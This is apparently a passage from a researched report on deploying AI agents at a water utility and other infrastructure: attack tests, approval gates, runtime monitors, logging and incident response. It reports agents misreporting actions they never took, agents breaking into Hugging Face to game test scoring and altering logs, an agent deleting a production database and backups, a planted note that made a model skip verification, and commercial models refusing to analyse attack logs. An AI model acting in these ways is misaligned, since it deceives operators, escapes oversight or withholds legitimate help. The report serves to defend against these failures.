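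For a network designer, the most useful finding is that one SCADA gateway held live, authenticated sessions to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. A zone diagram would show a link to that gateway as a single conduit, but whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all those controllers. This exposure came from the network, not the models, so a utility can check its own plant for it without running an attack. It is also why an agent should read tank levels from a staging server rather than the SCADA server, even if its SCADA account is supposed to be read-only.

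Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the test's objectives and environment, and that nobody has independently replicated the results. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the company also sells a product that diverts AI attackers, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Meeting all eight objectives does not mean that every attempt succeeded, because the models could try again after a failure.

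A second study supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. The security company Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best produced workable attack plans 89.5% to 92.9% of the time. But Frenos supplied the information and simulated the environments, and the models sometimes skipped essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. In a real intrusion reported in May by the security company Dragos, an attacker used commercial AI to single out a water-sector management interface in Mexico. Help Net Security writes that there was no evidence the attacker reached the control systems.

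These results are weak evidence about how likely the utility's own agent is to attack its plant, because Booz Allen told its models to break in, whereas the scheduling agent's job is to save electricity. The test also didn't measure how often a prompt injection would turn such an agent against its owner. The probability isn't zero, as the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The test shows how much a capable model may achieve once it has a hostile goal, a foothold and suitable tools. A hijacked scheduling agent would have the goal and perhaps the ability, but it could call only the few tools behind its gateway. If it could also run its own code and open connections to the control zone, its position would be much closer to that of Booz Allen's models. The utility can find out which case applies by testing from the agent's place in the business zone, using the agent's real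 credentials and tools, and listing every machine that responds. If the list includes anything in the control zone, the network has a conduit that is missing from the diagram.

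## From an agent's proposal to a physical action

The water utility's agent proposes pump schedules, and a person approves them before the plant fetches them. The utility may later want the agent to change set points by itself, for instance when power prices fall overnight. Whether that is wise depends on how fast a bad command could do harm and on what would stop it.

### Four degrees of control

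The agent's output passes through the gateway, the SCADA server and a controller before a valve moves. The utility can put a person or a fixed limit at different points on this path to give the agent more or less control over the equipment.

| Degree of control | What follows the agent's output | At the water utility | What can stop a bad command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person reads it and does the work | An operator types the schedule into the SCADA system | The operator, then the tank's own protections |
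| Approved command | Software carries it out after a person agrees | The plant fetches a schedule that the manager has approved | The manager, the plant's checks, then the tank's protections |
| Bounded automatic command | Software carries it out at once if it is within fixed limits | The agent moves the level at which pumping stops, between 3.5 and 4.5 m | The limits, then the tank's protections |
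| Unrestricted control | Software carries out whatever the agent requests | The agent runs any pump or valve and can change the limits | Only protections that the agent cannot reach |

In practice the boundaries are softer. An operator who copies in every schedule without reading it has turned advice into automatic control.

CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They are much less strict about active control, which they want operators to limit when no human is in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and they want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. This advice can allow a bounded automatic command, but it rules out letting a language model decide when to stop the inflow in an emergency.

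### Matching approval to the action

ASD's ACSC recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could classify its own requests as routine could bypass it. The utility's engineers might draw up the following list.

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | Rule |
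|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the level at which pumping stops by 10 cm | Slightly less stored water | Yes, within the hour | Automatic, within limits |
| Take pump 2 out of service | Low pressure if the standby pump fails | Usually, within minutes | One person approves |
| Drain the tank for cleaning | No reserve for a fire or a burst main | Only by refilling it, which takes hours | Two people approve |
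| Disconnect the float switch | Flooding downhill | Not once the water has spilled | Never available to the agent |

For an action that needs approval, the command could pass through these steps:

1. The gateway finds the action in the engineers' list and holds the request.
2. The operator's screen shows the exact command, the current tank level and the level that a simple calculation predicts afterwards. The readings come from the SCADA system and not from the agent's summary.
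3. The operator approves or rejects the command. An approval covers only that command and expires after, say, 15 minutes.
4. The plant checks its conditions again, because the level may have changed while the operator was deciding.
5. The controller moves the valve, and a position sensor confirms the movement.

If nobody answers at step 3, the gateway drops the request. ASD's ACSC similarly wants agents to stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. As with a failed gate, doing nothing is safe when the request is to drain the tank but not when it is to stop filling it.

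Approval requests also have to be rare enough for operators to review them properly. An agent that proposed a new set point every five minutes would generate 96 requests in an eight-hour shift. An operator who needed ten minutes for each could review only half of them and would probably stop reading them. This is a good reason to let small, reversible changes through automatically and have the operator review only the rest.

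### How much time the tank allows

Suppose the utility connects a second supply, which flows into the tank by gravity. Cutting power to the pumps no longer stops the water, so the tank needs an inlet valve. With the valve open, the net inflow is 0.1 cubic metres a second. The tank's surface area is 500 square metres, so the water rises by 0.0002 m a second, or 0.72 m an hour. The water starts at 4.0 m and must not exceed 4.8 m, a limit it reaches in 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

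A ten-minute approval fits comfortably, since the water rises only 12 cm in that time. But the valve also needs 300 seconds to close. If the full flow continued until the valve shut, the water would rise another 6 cm. The latest safe level for starting to close it is therefore

h_trip = h_max − (q/A) × t_close = 4.8 − 0.0002 × 300 = 4.74 m

where h_max is the limit, q the net inflow, A the tank's area and t_close the closing time. This leaves nothing for sensor error. If the sensor can read 2 cm low, the valve must start to close when the reading reaches 4.72 m.

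If a human has ten minutes to approve the action, the request must reach the operator even earlier, before the water passes 4.60 m at 50 minutes after the start. An alarm at 4.65 m would leave too little time for approval, even though it would look early on the screen.

Some decisions on a power grid must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. Protective relays on a high-voltage line typically detect a short circuit and open a breaker within about a tenth of a second. A language model would also be too slow to make this decision, but an agent could still suggest new relay settings days ahead for engineers to test and approve.

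### The independent trip

For the last few centimetres, the utility needs a protection that works without the agent or the operator. A safety instrumented system would work like this at the tank:

1. A second level sensor, separate from the one that SCADA uses, measures the water.
2. A small logic unit compares the reading with 4.72 m. It runs no AI model, and neither the agent's gateway nor the business network can reach it.
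3. At 4.72 m, the unit closes a second inlet valve. Engineers call this a trip.
4. The valve stays closed until a person has found the cause and reset the unit.

The trip level is reliable only if the figures used to set it are accurate. If wear increased the valve's closing time from 300 seconds to 450, the water would rise 9 cm after the trip. From a true level of 4.74 m, it would reach 4.83 m and overflow. The utility therefore has to time the valve regularly.

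Trips are expensive in many plants. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) points out that shutting down a chemical plant forfeits production and exposes the plant to the shutdown and start-up phases, when accidents are concentrated. A chemical plant cannot stop as easily as a train, which can halt safely almost anywhere. Operators would therefore like something to intervene before a trip and keep the process running.

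### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design uses two controllers and a monitor. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, runs the process most of the time, and a simple, well-tested controller is the backup. The monitor switches to the backup before the process reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it within safe limits.

The monitor can allow a command without checking whether it is correct. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a system can safely execute a command of unknown quality if it can recover from the resulting state. This approach suits language models well because engineers can rarely say whether a pump schedule is the right one, but they can calculate whether the tank will stay below a given level.

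Sha's example of a system in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

At the water utility, the agent would be the complex controller, and the ordinary controller with its fixed set points would be the simple one. If the monitor checks the level once a minute, the water can rise 1.2 cm before the next check and another 6 cm while the ordinary controller closes its valve. To keep the peak below the trip level of 4.72 m, the monitor has to switch control to the ordinary controller at about 4.64 m, before any allowance for error in the monitor's own sensor. The tank then returns to its ordinary set points and the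 supply continues.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, the simple controller must act in time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed. The first property means that the monitor must not run as a tool the agent can reconfigure. The tank calculation addresses the second property.

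The design also applies to systems without AI. Sha uses the same idea for a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine, treating the patient as the component that nobody can verify. A utility could sensibly put its human operators behind the same monitor, since a tired operator can also overfill the tank.

The main difficulty is determining which states the simple controller can recover from. If engineers include too many, the monitor switches to it too late, and if they include too few, the monitor switches while the better controller could still run safely. If the inflow doubled, the level in the tank would rise 12 cm while the valve closed, so the monitor would have to act at a level about 7 cm lower. Setting the monitor permanently for that worst case would leave roughly 36 cubic metres of storage unused on every ordinary day.

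*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by doing the hard calculations in advance and selecting the right region for current conditions while the system runs. On a wheeled robot following a path, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. The method needs a mathematical model of the machine, which is easy to build for a tank but much harder for a whole water network with hundreds of valves.

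A monitor can also adjust a command instead of taking over. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls this an active set invariance filter, which changes the command only as much as safety requires. If the agent asked the pumps to fill the tank to 4.9 m, the filter might lower the target to 4.6 m. Jäger and colleagues object that such filters can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary and wear out the actuators. For a slow tank with one valve, the simple handover seems better.

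### Language models at the controls

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change set points on a real plant that dries and conditions air for a test chamber in South Korea. Every command went through a safety layer outside the agent. The layer checked whether the run allowed that set point, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. It then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the result.

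The agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen named a set point that the run did not allow, nine exceeded a limit on the total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. These refusals don't measure how often agents issue dangerous commands, because Joo and Kim deliberately did not tell the agents which set point they could use. They do show that the agents tried every control that seemed relevant to the goal, which would be a problem on a plant without such a layer.

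The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported set-point changes that they had not made. One agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and it claimed to have confirmed the new values for four of them. It twice saw that the set point had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. An operator relying on that agent's summary would have approved the next step on the basis of changes that were never made, so the approval screen needs to show readings that don't come from the agent.

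Alhazmi tested a harder job in simulation, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant that becomes unstable without control. Language models supervised the plant's basic controllers through 13 situations, each repeated with three patterns of sensor noise, for up to 48 simulated hours. A language model could change set points within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had already built, run an approved procedure, do nothing or order a shutdown, but it could not command a valve directly. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for most changes, against a simulation of what would follow.

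| Supervisor | Runs kept within limits, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Basic controllers alone | 24 |
| Controllers with the engineers' protective functions on | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |

Alhazmi concludes that these results contradict the view that language models are too random to trust in or above a safety-critical loop. The results do weaken that view, but the engineers' own functions did equally well without a model, and so did a fixed table of rules that switched those functions on in response to alarms. The model was clearly better at diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rule table did so in 2. Such diagnoses would help an operator a great deal, and the model could provide them without authority to act.

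The failures also show a weakness in checking one action at a time. In one run, GLM-5.2 mistook a harmless disturbance for a serious fault. It made a series of changes, each of which passed the checks, until a vessel ran low and the plant tripped. The models intervened unnecessarily in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, although only this one ended badly. Removing the checks from Sonnet-5's runs did not change the outcome. Alhazmi takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own, but it also means the experiment barely tested the checks. As with the utility's clean work orders, no trips in 39 runs is compatible with a true trip rate of up to about 8%.

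*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a language model that set targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. When the column had to reach a new target far from its usual operating point, the model in its best cases accumulated at most 36% of the error of a standard advanced controller. When the column only had to hold steady against disturbances, the model accumulated about ten times the controller's error. Rosenthal recommends using conventional control by default and a language model only where the plant needs a new plan. The utility's arrangement already fits this, as the agent plans the night's pumping and the controller holds the level.

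Rosenthal's safety gate copied the simulated plant's state, simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal, and checked the result against nine limits. Of its 590 interventions in the main test, 534 occurred because the normal operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, so the gate could intervene even when the plant was operating normally. A utility that routinely filled its tank to 4.64 m would have the same problem, and the monitor would take over from the agent every night.

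None of these experiments had a human approver, and Alhazmi explicitly makes no comparison with human operators. The experiments don't measure how often an operator would catch a bad proposal, or whether the operator would do better than the model alone. The case for human approval rests more on judgement and on responsibility for the outcome than on numbers like those in the table.

### Checks that depend on the agent's data

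A monitor that predicts the effect of a command needs accurate information about the plant. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate that calculates the effect of each command on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points, and blocks commands that would overload a line or cut off part of the network. In 500 trials, a random generator standing in for a hijacked agent proposed 421 unsafe actions. The gate let none of them through, while a filter that looked for suspicious text let through 210.

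Rafy acknowledges that the gate scored perfectly because the gate and the test used the same model of the grid to decide what was unsafe. When Rafy made the lines' true capacity 20% lower than the gate's records showed, the gate accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. The worn valve at the water tank involves the same kind of error.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested approval gates against falsified data in a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Operators asked to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage. A gate that relied on the same estimate of the grid as the agent approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A second gate, which also took readings from up to four customer meters that the attacker did not control and recalculated the result from them, approved 3.1%.

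The second gate protected better but rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the first, although Xia deliberately placed all the requests close to the voltage limit. When the attacker tailored the false data to the second gate, the share of unsafe requests it approved rose to 20%. Extra readings help only if the gate can use them to override the suspect estimate. Blending the same four readings into that estimate worked much less well.

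Xia then had three Claude models decide on the requests in 1,500 runs. With no gate but with access to the independent meters, the models usually checked the meters unprompted, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data caused a violation. A planted note saying that verification was unnecessary then led the smallest model to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. The gate outside the agent would have blocked both. The models' tendency to check the meters helps, but the utility cannot rely on it once an attacker can write to the agent.

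At the tank, the corresponding mistake would be to give the monitor the same level sensor as the agent. If that sensor stuck at 4.0 m, the agent would keep filling the tank until it overflowed, and the monitor, reading the same 4.0 m, would not stop it. The rule that a safety instrumented system must have its own sensor predates language models by decades, and Xia's simulation gives a rough idea of the possible consequences of ignoring it.

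### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of more autonomy start from the weaknesses of human control. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that recovery from faults still depends heavily on operators, who must interpret alarms, diagrams, procedures and trends and then find a way to a safe state without a shutdown. Alhazmi adds that mishandled abnormal situations are a leading contributor to accidents in the process industries. Human control is therefore fallible, and a fault can spread while the system waits for an operator to act.

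Staffing strengthens the argument. A small utility may have one person on call at night, perhaps half an hour's drive from the pumping station. An agent can run around the clock, and in Alhazmi's tests the models cost between $0.07 and $2.32 per run, excluding the surrounding engineering.

The speed argument applies mainly to problems that develop over a few minutes and that nobody has written a rule for. The fastest decisions, like opening a breaker, are too fast for a language model and are already handled by conventional automation. At the tank, a person has 50 minutes to receive the request. Even for problems that develop over a few minutes, Vyas and colleagues treat the model as a planner under constraints, with a separate validator checking each proposal before anything moves. They also list the model's delay among the limits on its use.

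The staffing argument is harder to answer, because an approval requirement gives no protection if the approver is asleep. But instead of approving each command, the manager could set limits for the night before going home, such as a tank level between 3.0 and 4.5 m and no more than six pump starts. The agent could then follow power prices within those limits. The monitor would return the tank to its ordinary set points if the level left the approved range, and the agent would still have no access to the independent trip. ASD's ACSC recommends widening autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures, so the utility could begin with narrower limits and a few nights when an operator is watching. It should also run some nights without the agent, so that staff keep the manual skills they would need in an outage.

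## Detecting, stopping and recovering from agent failures

If the manager sets limits for the night and goes home, the agent may work for eight hours before anyone looks at what it did. In the morning she needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's report. If something goes wrong at 3 a.m., someone has to notice, stop the agent and keep the water running.

### What to record

The utility needs at least four kinds of record. The examples come from the agent's order to inspect pump 2 and its attempt to have the float switch disconnected.

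| Record | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The scheduling agent, in its night role | Which credentials to revoke |
| Tool call | Work-order tool, "pump 2", "inspect motor" | What the agent tried to do |
| Refused action | "Disconnect float switch", refused because the switch is a protective device | Early warning of an attack or a fault |
| Effect | The order exists in the work-order system, and pump 2 stopped at 02:14 | What actually happened |

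The record of an action's effect has to come from the system that receives the command. A gateway log shows only that the gateway forwarded a request, and Joo and Kim's agents reported set-point changes they had never made. Comparing the gateway's log with the receiving system's also exposes actions that bypassed the gateway. If the SCADA server shows a new set point at 02:14 and the gateway has no matching request, either a person made the change or the agent reached the server another way.

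The utility should also keep the text that the agent read, because otherwise nobody could trace a bad order to a comment in an old order. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted something similar, which ExecutiveGov calls "reasoning-layer telemetry".

All this produces a lot of data. Coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request, according to research by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. The figures come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article that BeyondTrust sponsored.

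CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, released in August 2026, addresses this problem of volume. CISA wrote it for US federal agencies but encourages infrastructure operators to measure their own plans against it. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that logs should reveal suspicious activity almost as it happens and let investigators reconstruct events afterwards. Spotting activity that quickly needs fast, expensive storage, while older records can move somewhere cheaper. The federal baseline keeps logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

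Keeping login records for a year may not be long enough if an agent reads old documents. If an attacker planted the float-switch comment 18 months before the agent read it, the login records that could identify the attacker may already be gone. The utility could reasonably keep each account's login records for as long as the agent can read what that account wrote.

CISA also warns that a connected log source can still be useless if its data arrive late or carry unreliable timestamps. At the utility, a SCADA clock running four minutes slow would make a valve appear to move before the agent requested it. CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data, so the agent's summary of the night would not count as a record of events.

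### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of a mistake, or an attacker can make it do so. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents altered some logs they could reach, but investigators did not see them succeed in changing the authoritative record. The investigators could therefore study what the agents had done.

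At the water utility, the gateway and the SCADA server should each send their log entries to a separate store that accepts new records but does not allow changes to existing ones. Neither the agent nor the staff who configure it should have an account there. CISA wants operators to protect logging systems as security-critical, because an intruder who compromises them can prevent detection and corrupt evidence. It also advises against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in an analytics platform, which may strip out details when it processes incoming records.

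### The Hugging Face break-in

The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack were taking an OpenAI test of hacking skills. Greenblatt found that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to a forensic account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI also confirmed its models had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

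The test environment did not contain the agents, and OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails because it was relying on that environment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This weakened guardrails that might have limited the damage. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the newspaper that switching off safeguards is a human decision and objected to describing the attack as an AI acting on its own. His objection is reasonable because an operator can change that decision before the next test.

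OpenAI also had several warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, but it missed them or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report. Greenblatt adds that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards since May. Alerts are of little use unless someone is responsible for acting on them.

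Hugging Face's detection worked better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company closed the intruder's way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The old alerting was probably slower, since the intruder had moved through several systems over a weekend.

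Hugging Face then tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack logs, but they refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A utility that plans to use AI in an investigation should therefore test its chosen model on similar logs beforehand.

OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible. OpenAI (2026) lists the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers and says that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour. Their investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so what is known about failures on OpenAI's side comes largely from the company's own report.

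Escapes on this scale seem to be rare. Lebanon24 reports that one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, about one in 23,500. That count includes only incidents the laboratory noticed, and it is weak evidence about agents working in a utility.

### The ten practices, stage by stage

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents of this kind. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, but may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. The details below come from National Law Review and from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

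**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** The agencies expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Operators should limit each agent's access, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations, and, where possible, discard machines after one use. They also need a quick way to block or terminate an agent, and they need to practice using it. Senior leaders must accept the assessed risk before a test or deployment starts. The agencies allow AI systems to test the controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, so the water utility could not use an AI tester on its live pumps.

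**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Operators should write down what each agent may do and watch the model, the scaffolding, the host machine and the network. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that no legitimate task would touch. For example, the utility could add a fictitious pump 9 to its asset register and investigate any order for it. A monitor may be an AI model that reads the agent's output, so the agencies want operators to assume that this output could contain an attack on the monitor, and to test monitors against such attacks.

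**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** An operator should automatically shut down the affected run, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent accessed. Shutdown rules should also cover a monitor that fails or shows signs of tampering. Investigators need time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that include refused actions, and people should verify the key facts. If investigators use a model to cross-check, it should come from a different family than the agent's. The agencies also want operators to preserve the weights of the agent's model, which are the numbers that define its behaviour. A utility that rents its model cannot access the weights and would have to ask in its contract for the provider to preserve them.

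**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting an agent, the operator should rebuild its software from verified copies and check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by sending the recorded tool calls to the gateway again. This is more reliable than giving the model the same text again, because the model might happen to behave well the second time. Developers should also make sure that recovery during training does not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

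**Report (practices 8 to 10).** Operators should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it only passed through them, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. They should make any reports to government that the law requires, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA. Where appropriate, they should also inform the public as early as feasible.

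Most of the first seven practices apply to a utility with little change. They reduce the damage an agent does while escaping a boundary, but they don't cover how an operator can keep a physical process running after the agent is shut down.

### Outside victims and identity logs

Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices overlook identity logs and the outside victims of an incident. An operator can read its agent's transcripts, but a victim can see only its own systems, which may record little more than which account connected, from where and when.

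The Hugging Face case partly supports him. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not yet know which model had attacked it. OpenAI's statement came five days later. During those five days, a practice of sharing transcripts could not have helped, because Hugging Face did not know whom to ask for them.

The objection is slightly overstated. The practices on reporting do cover third parties, and the document refers to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarises is more moderate. It describes identity as the strongest part of the guidance, even though the document rarely uses the word, and argues that responders should first ask whose credentials an action used. BeyondTrust sells identity security and so has an interest in this conclusion,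 but the advice is sound because responders can usually look up a credential within minutes, while establishing an agent's reasons may take weeks.

The article also proposes a useful test of readiness, based on how quickly an organisation can list every credential a given agent can use. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has a checklist for potential victims that covers whether their incident plan deals with a supplier's internal test breaking into their systems, and whether it includes a contact to call and a list of what to request. The water utility could add its model supplier's emergency number to its plan today.

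### NIST's planned changes

NIST published its current incident guidance, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025 and describes it as a way to build incident response into an organisation's wider management of cyber risk (NIST, 2025). MeriTalk reports that, besides possibly splitting the guidance into a Part A and a Part B, NIST plans related guidance on incidents involving training data, models, agents and suppliers. NIST may also update its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence.

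NIST also intends to set up a community where organisations share lessons and run exercises. Participants at the workshop behind these plans heard that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for that event, quotes the US government's aim of minimising the effects on critical services when AI systems fail. The first thing for a utility to work on is therefore the speed of containment, which it can estimate without waiting for the new guidance.

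### How much an agent can do before someone stops it

The number of actions an agent takes before containment is roughly

N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_revoke)

where r is its rate of action and the three times are the delays in noticing the problem, deciding to stop the agent and cutting off its access. Suppose the utility's agent sends 10 requests a minute. An alert reaches the on-call engineer after five minutes, she takes four to decide, and revoking the agent's credentials takes three. The total is 12 minutes, or 120 actions. The gateway will refuse some of them, so 120 is the number of attempts and not of harmful effects.

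The decision is often the easiest delay to shorten. FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hypothetical analyst who detects a stolen login but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. A utility could prevent this at no cost by naming the approver in advance. It could also let the gateway suspend the agent after a burst of refusals. If that took one minute, the total would fall to about 10 actions.

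Long-lived credentials can make the estimate far too low, because the formula assumes that revocation ends the access. If an attacker has copied one of the agent's tokens without the engineer's knowledge, the copy still works after she blocks the agent, until it expires. At the same rate, a token with 15 minutes left allows up to 150 more actions, and one with eight hours left allows up to 4,800. A static key with no expiry date sets no limit. Isolating the agent's machine won't help either, since the copy is somewhere else. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that isolating a single host may not be enough to stop an agent, and wanted more attention to revoking credentials.

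A short lifetime does nothing to speed up detection, though. Until someone notices a problem, the agent simply renews its token as usual.

Keys from outside suppliers are even harder to revoke. Lebanon24 describes a leak at the company OpenCode that exposed some users' keys for AI services. Only the issuing company could cancel a key, at the request of an account holder who might not know about the leak. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night.

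Two real cases show that a slow agent can do as much as a fast one. The 17,600 actions recovered at Hugging Face span about 108 hours, an average of 2.7 a minute. (The Decoder gives the duration as two and a half days, or nearly five a minute.) *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months while evading its moderator, an average of about one edit every eight minutes. An alarm set at ten actions a minute would probably have missed much of this activity. A daily limit, such as the utility's cap of ten work orders, would have caught it on the first day.

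### PocketOS and the limits of fast detection

The estimate includes the number of actions but not the harm each one does. An agent that deletes a production database and its backups, as one did at the software company PocketOS, may finish before anyone can stop it, even if containment takes only a minute.

A narrower role or an approval step would have prevented the agent's deletion. The backups failed because the agent could delete them too. Backups that an agent can delete still protect against a broken disk, but not against the agent.

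The water utility should keep copies of the controllers' programs, the ordinary set points and the asset register under a separate account that no agent can use, with at least one copy offline. The gateway uses the asset register to recognise the float switch as a protective device, so it could not apply that rule without the register. The utility should also practise restoring from the copies. With nightly copies, it can still lose up to a day of work orders.

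Neither PocketOS nor Hugging Face was running an industrial control system, so both could take a machine offline and rebuild it without first checking how that would affect physical equipment such as pumps.

### Stopping an agent that runs equipment

Suppose the utility has let its agent control the tank within limits. At 10 p.m. the water stands at 4.0 m, and the agent has switched off the pumps and closed the inlet to wait for cheaper power at 2 a.m. At 10.05 the engineer sees a strange series of refusals and revokes the agent's access, which ends the attack but leaves the pumps off. If the town draws 150 cubic metres an hour, the tank falls by 30 cm an hour and reaches its minimum level of, say, 1.5 m at about 6.20 a.m., just as people get up. The float switch and the independent trip don't help, because they protect only against overfilling.

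The opposite case leaves less time. With the inlet open, the water rises 0.72 m an hour, so it gains 14 cm during 12 minutes of containment. If the only fallback is an operator who lives half an hour from the station, it gains another 36 cm before she arrives. Starting from 4.4 m, it would pass the 4.8 m limit before she got there unless the trip worked. The first fallback should therefore be ordinary automation, and the second should be manual operation.

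A stop procedure for the utility could look like this:

1. The engineer presses one control, which makes the gateway refuse all the agent's requests and revokes its credentials.
2. The same control returns the pump controllers to their ordinary set points. If that signal fails, each controller does so by itself when the agent's last set point expires.
3. An operator checks the level and the flow on instruments that the agent cannot influence.
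4. Staff cancel whatever the agent left behind, such as queued work orders and schedules that the plant has not yet fetched. If a crew is already on its way to the float switch, someone phones them.
5. If a controller doesn't respond, someone drives to the station and runs the pumps by hand.

The utility has to test stopping the agent before it needs to do so. In slides for NIST's workshop, Saul (2026), who manages Amazon's cloud incident-response team, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. FedScoop suggests that exercises record how long each decision took and how the response affected the service. On a quiet afternoon, the utility could stop the agent without warning the control room and time each step. It might find that nobody has updated the ordinary set points since a new housing estate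 raised demand, or that the only person who knew how to start pump 2 by hand has retired.

Tests also matter because many shutdowns will have nothing to do with an attack. If the utility follows the agencies' advice and shuts the agent down whenever a monitor fails, a full disk on the log server could trigger the fallback. Staff who don't trust the fallback will be tempted to leave the agent running without its monitor. Japan AISI warns of the opposite mistake, excessive shutdown. If the fallback works, the utility can leave the agent off for a week while investigators go through its logs, and pay a little more for electricity.

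## Failures shared by agents, suppliers and sectors

Switching off an agent for a week limits the damage from that agent, provided everything else the utility relies on still works. A fault can spread more widely in three ways. An agent may accept another agent's false output or instruction, many operators may depend on the same model, tool or cloud provider, and an outage in one sector may remove a service that another needs.

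### From one agent to the next

Suppose the utility's forecasting agent misreads a spreadsheet and predicts that the town will draw 900 cubic metres overnight, when the true figure is 300. The scheduling agent plans to pump 1,000 cubic metres and calculates that the tank will gain 100. The tank would actually gain 700, but it has room for only 400. A third agent checks the schedule against the same forecast, also calculates a gain of 100 and approves the schedule. All three agents have stayed within their permissions, and only the protections at the tank can prevent an overflow.

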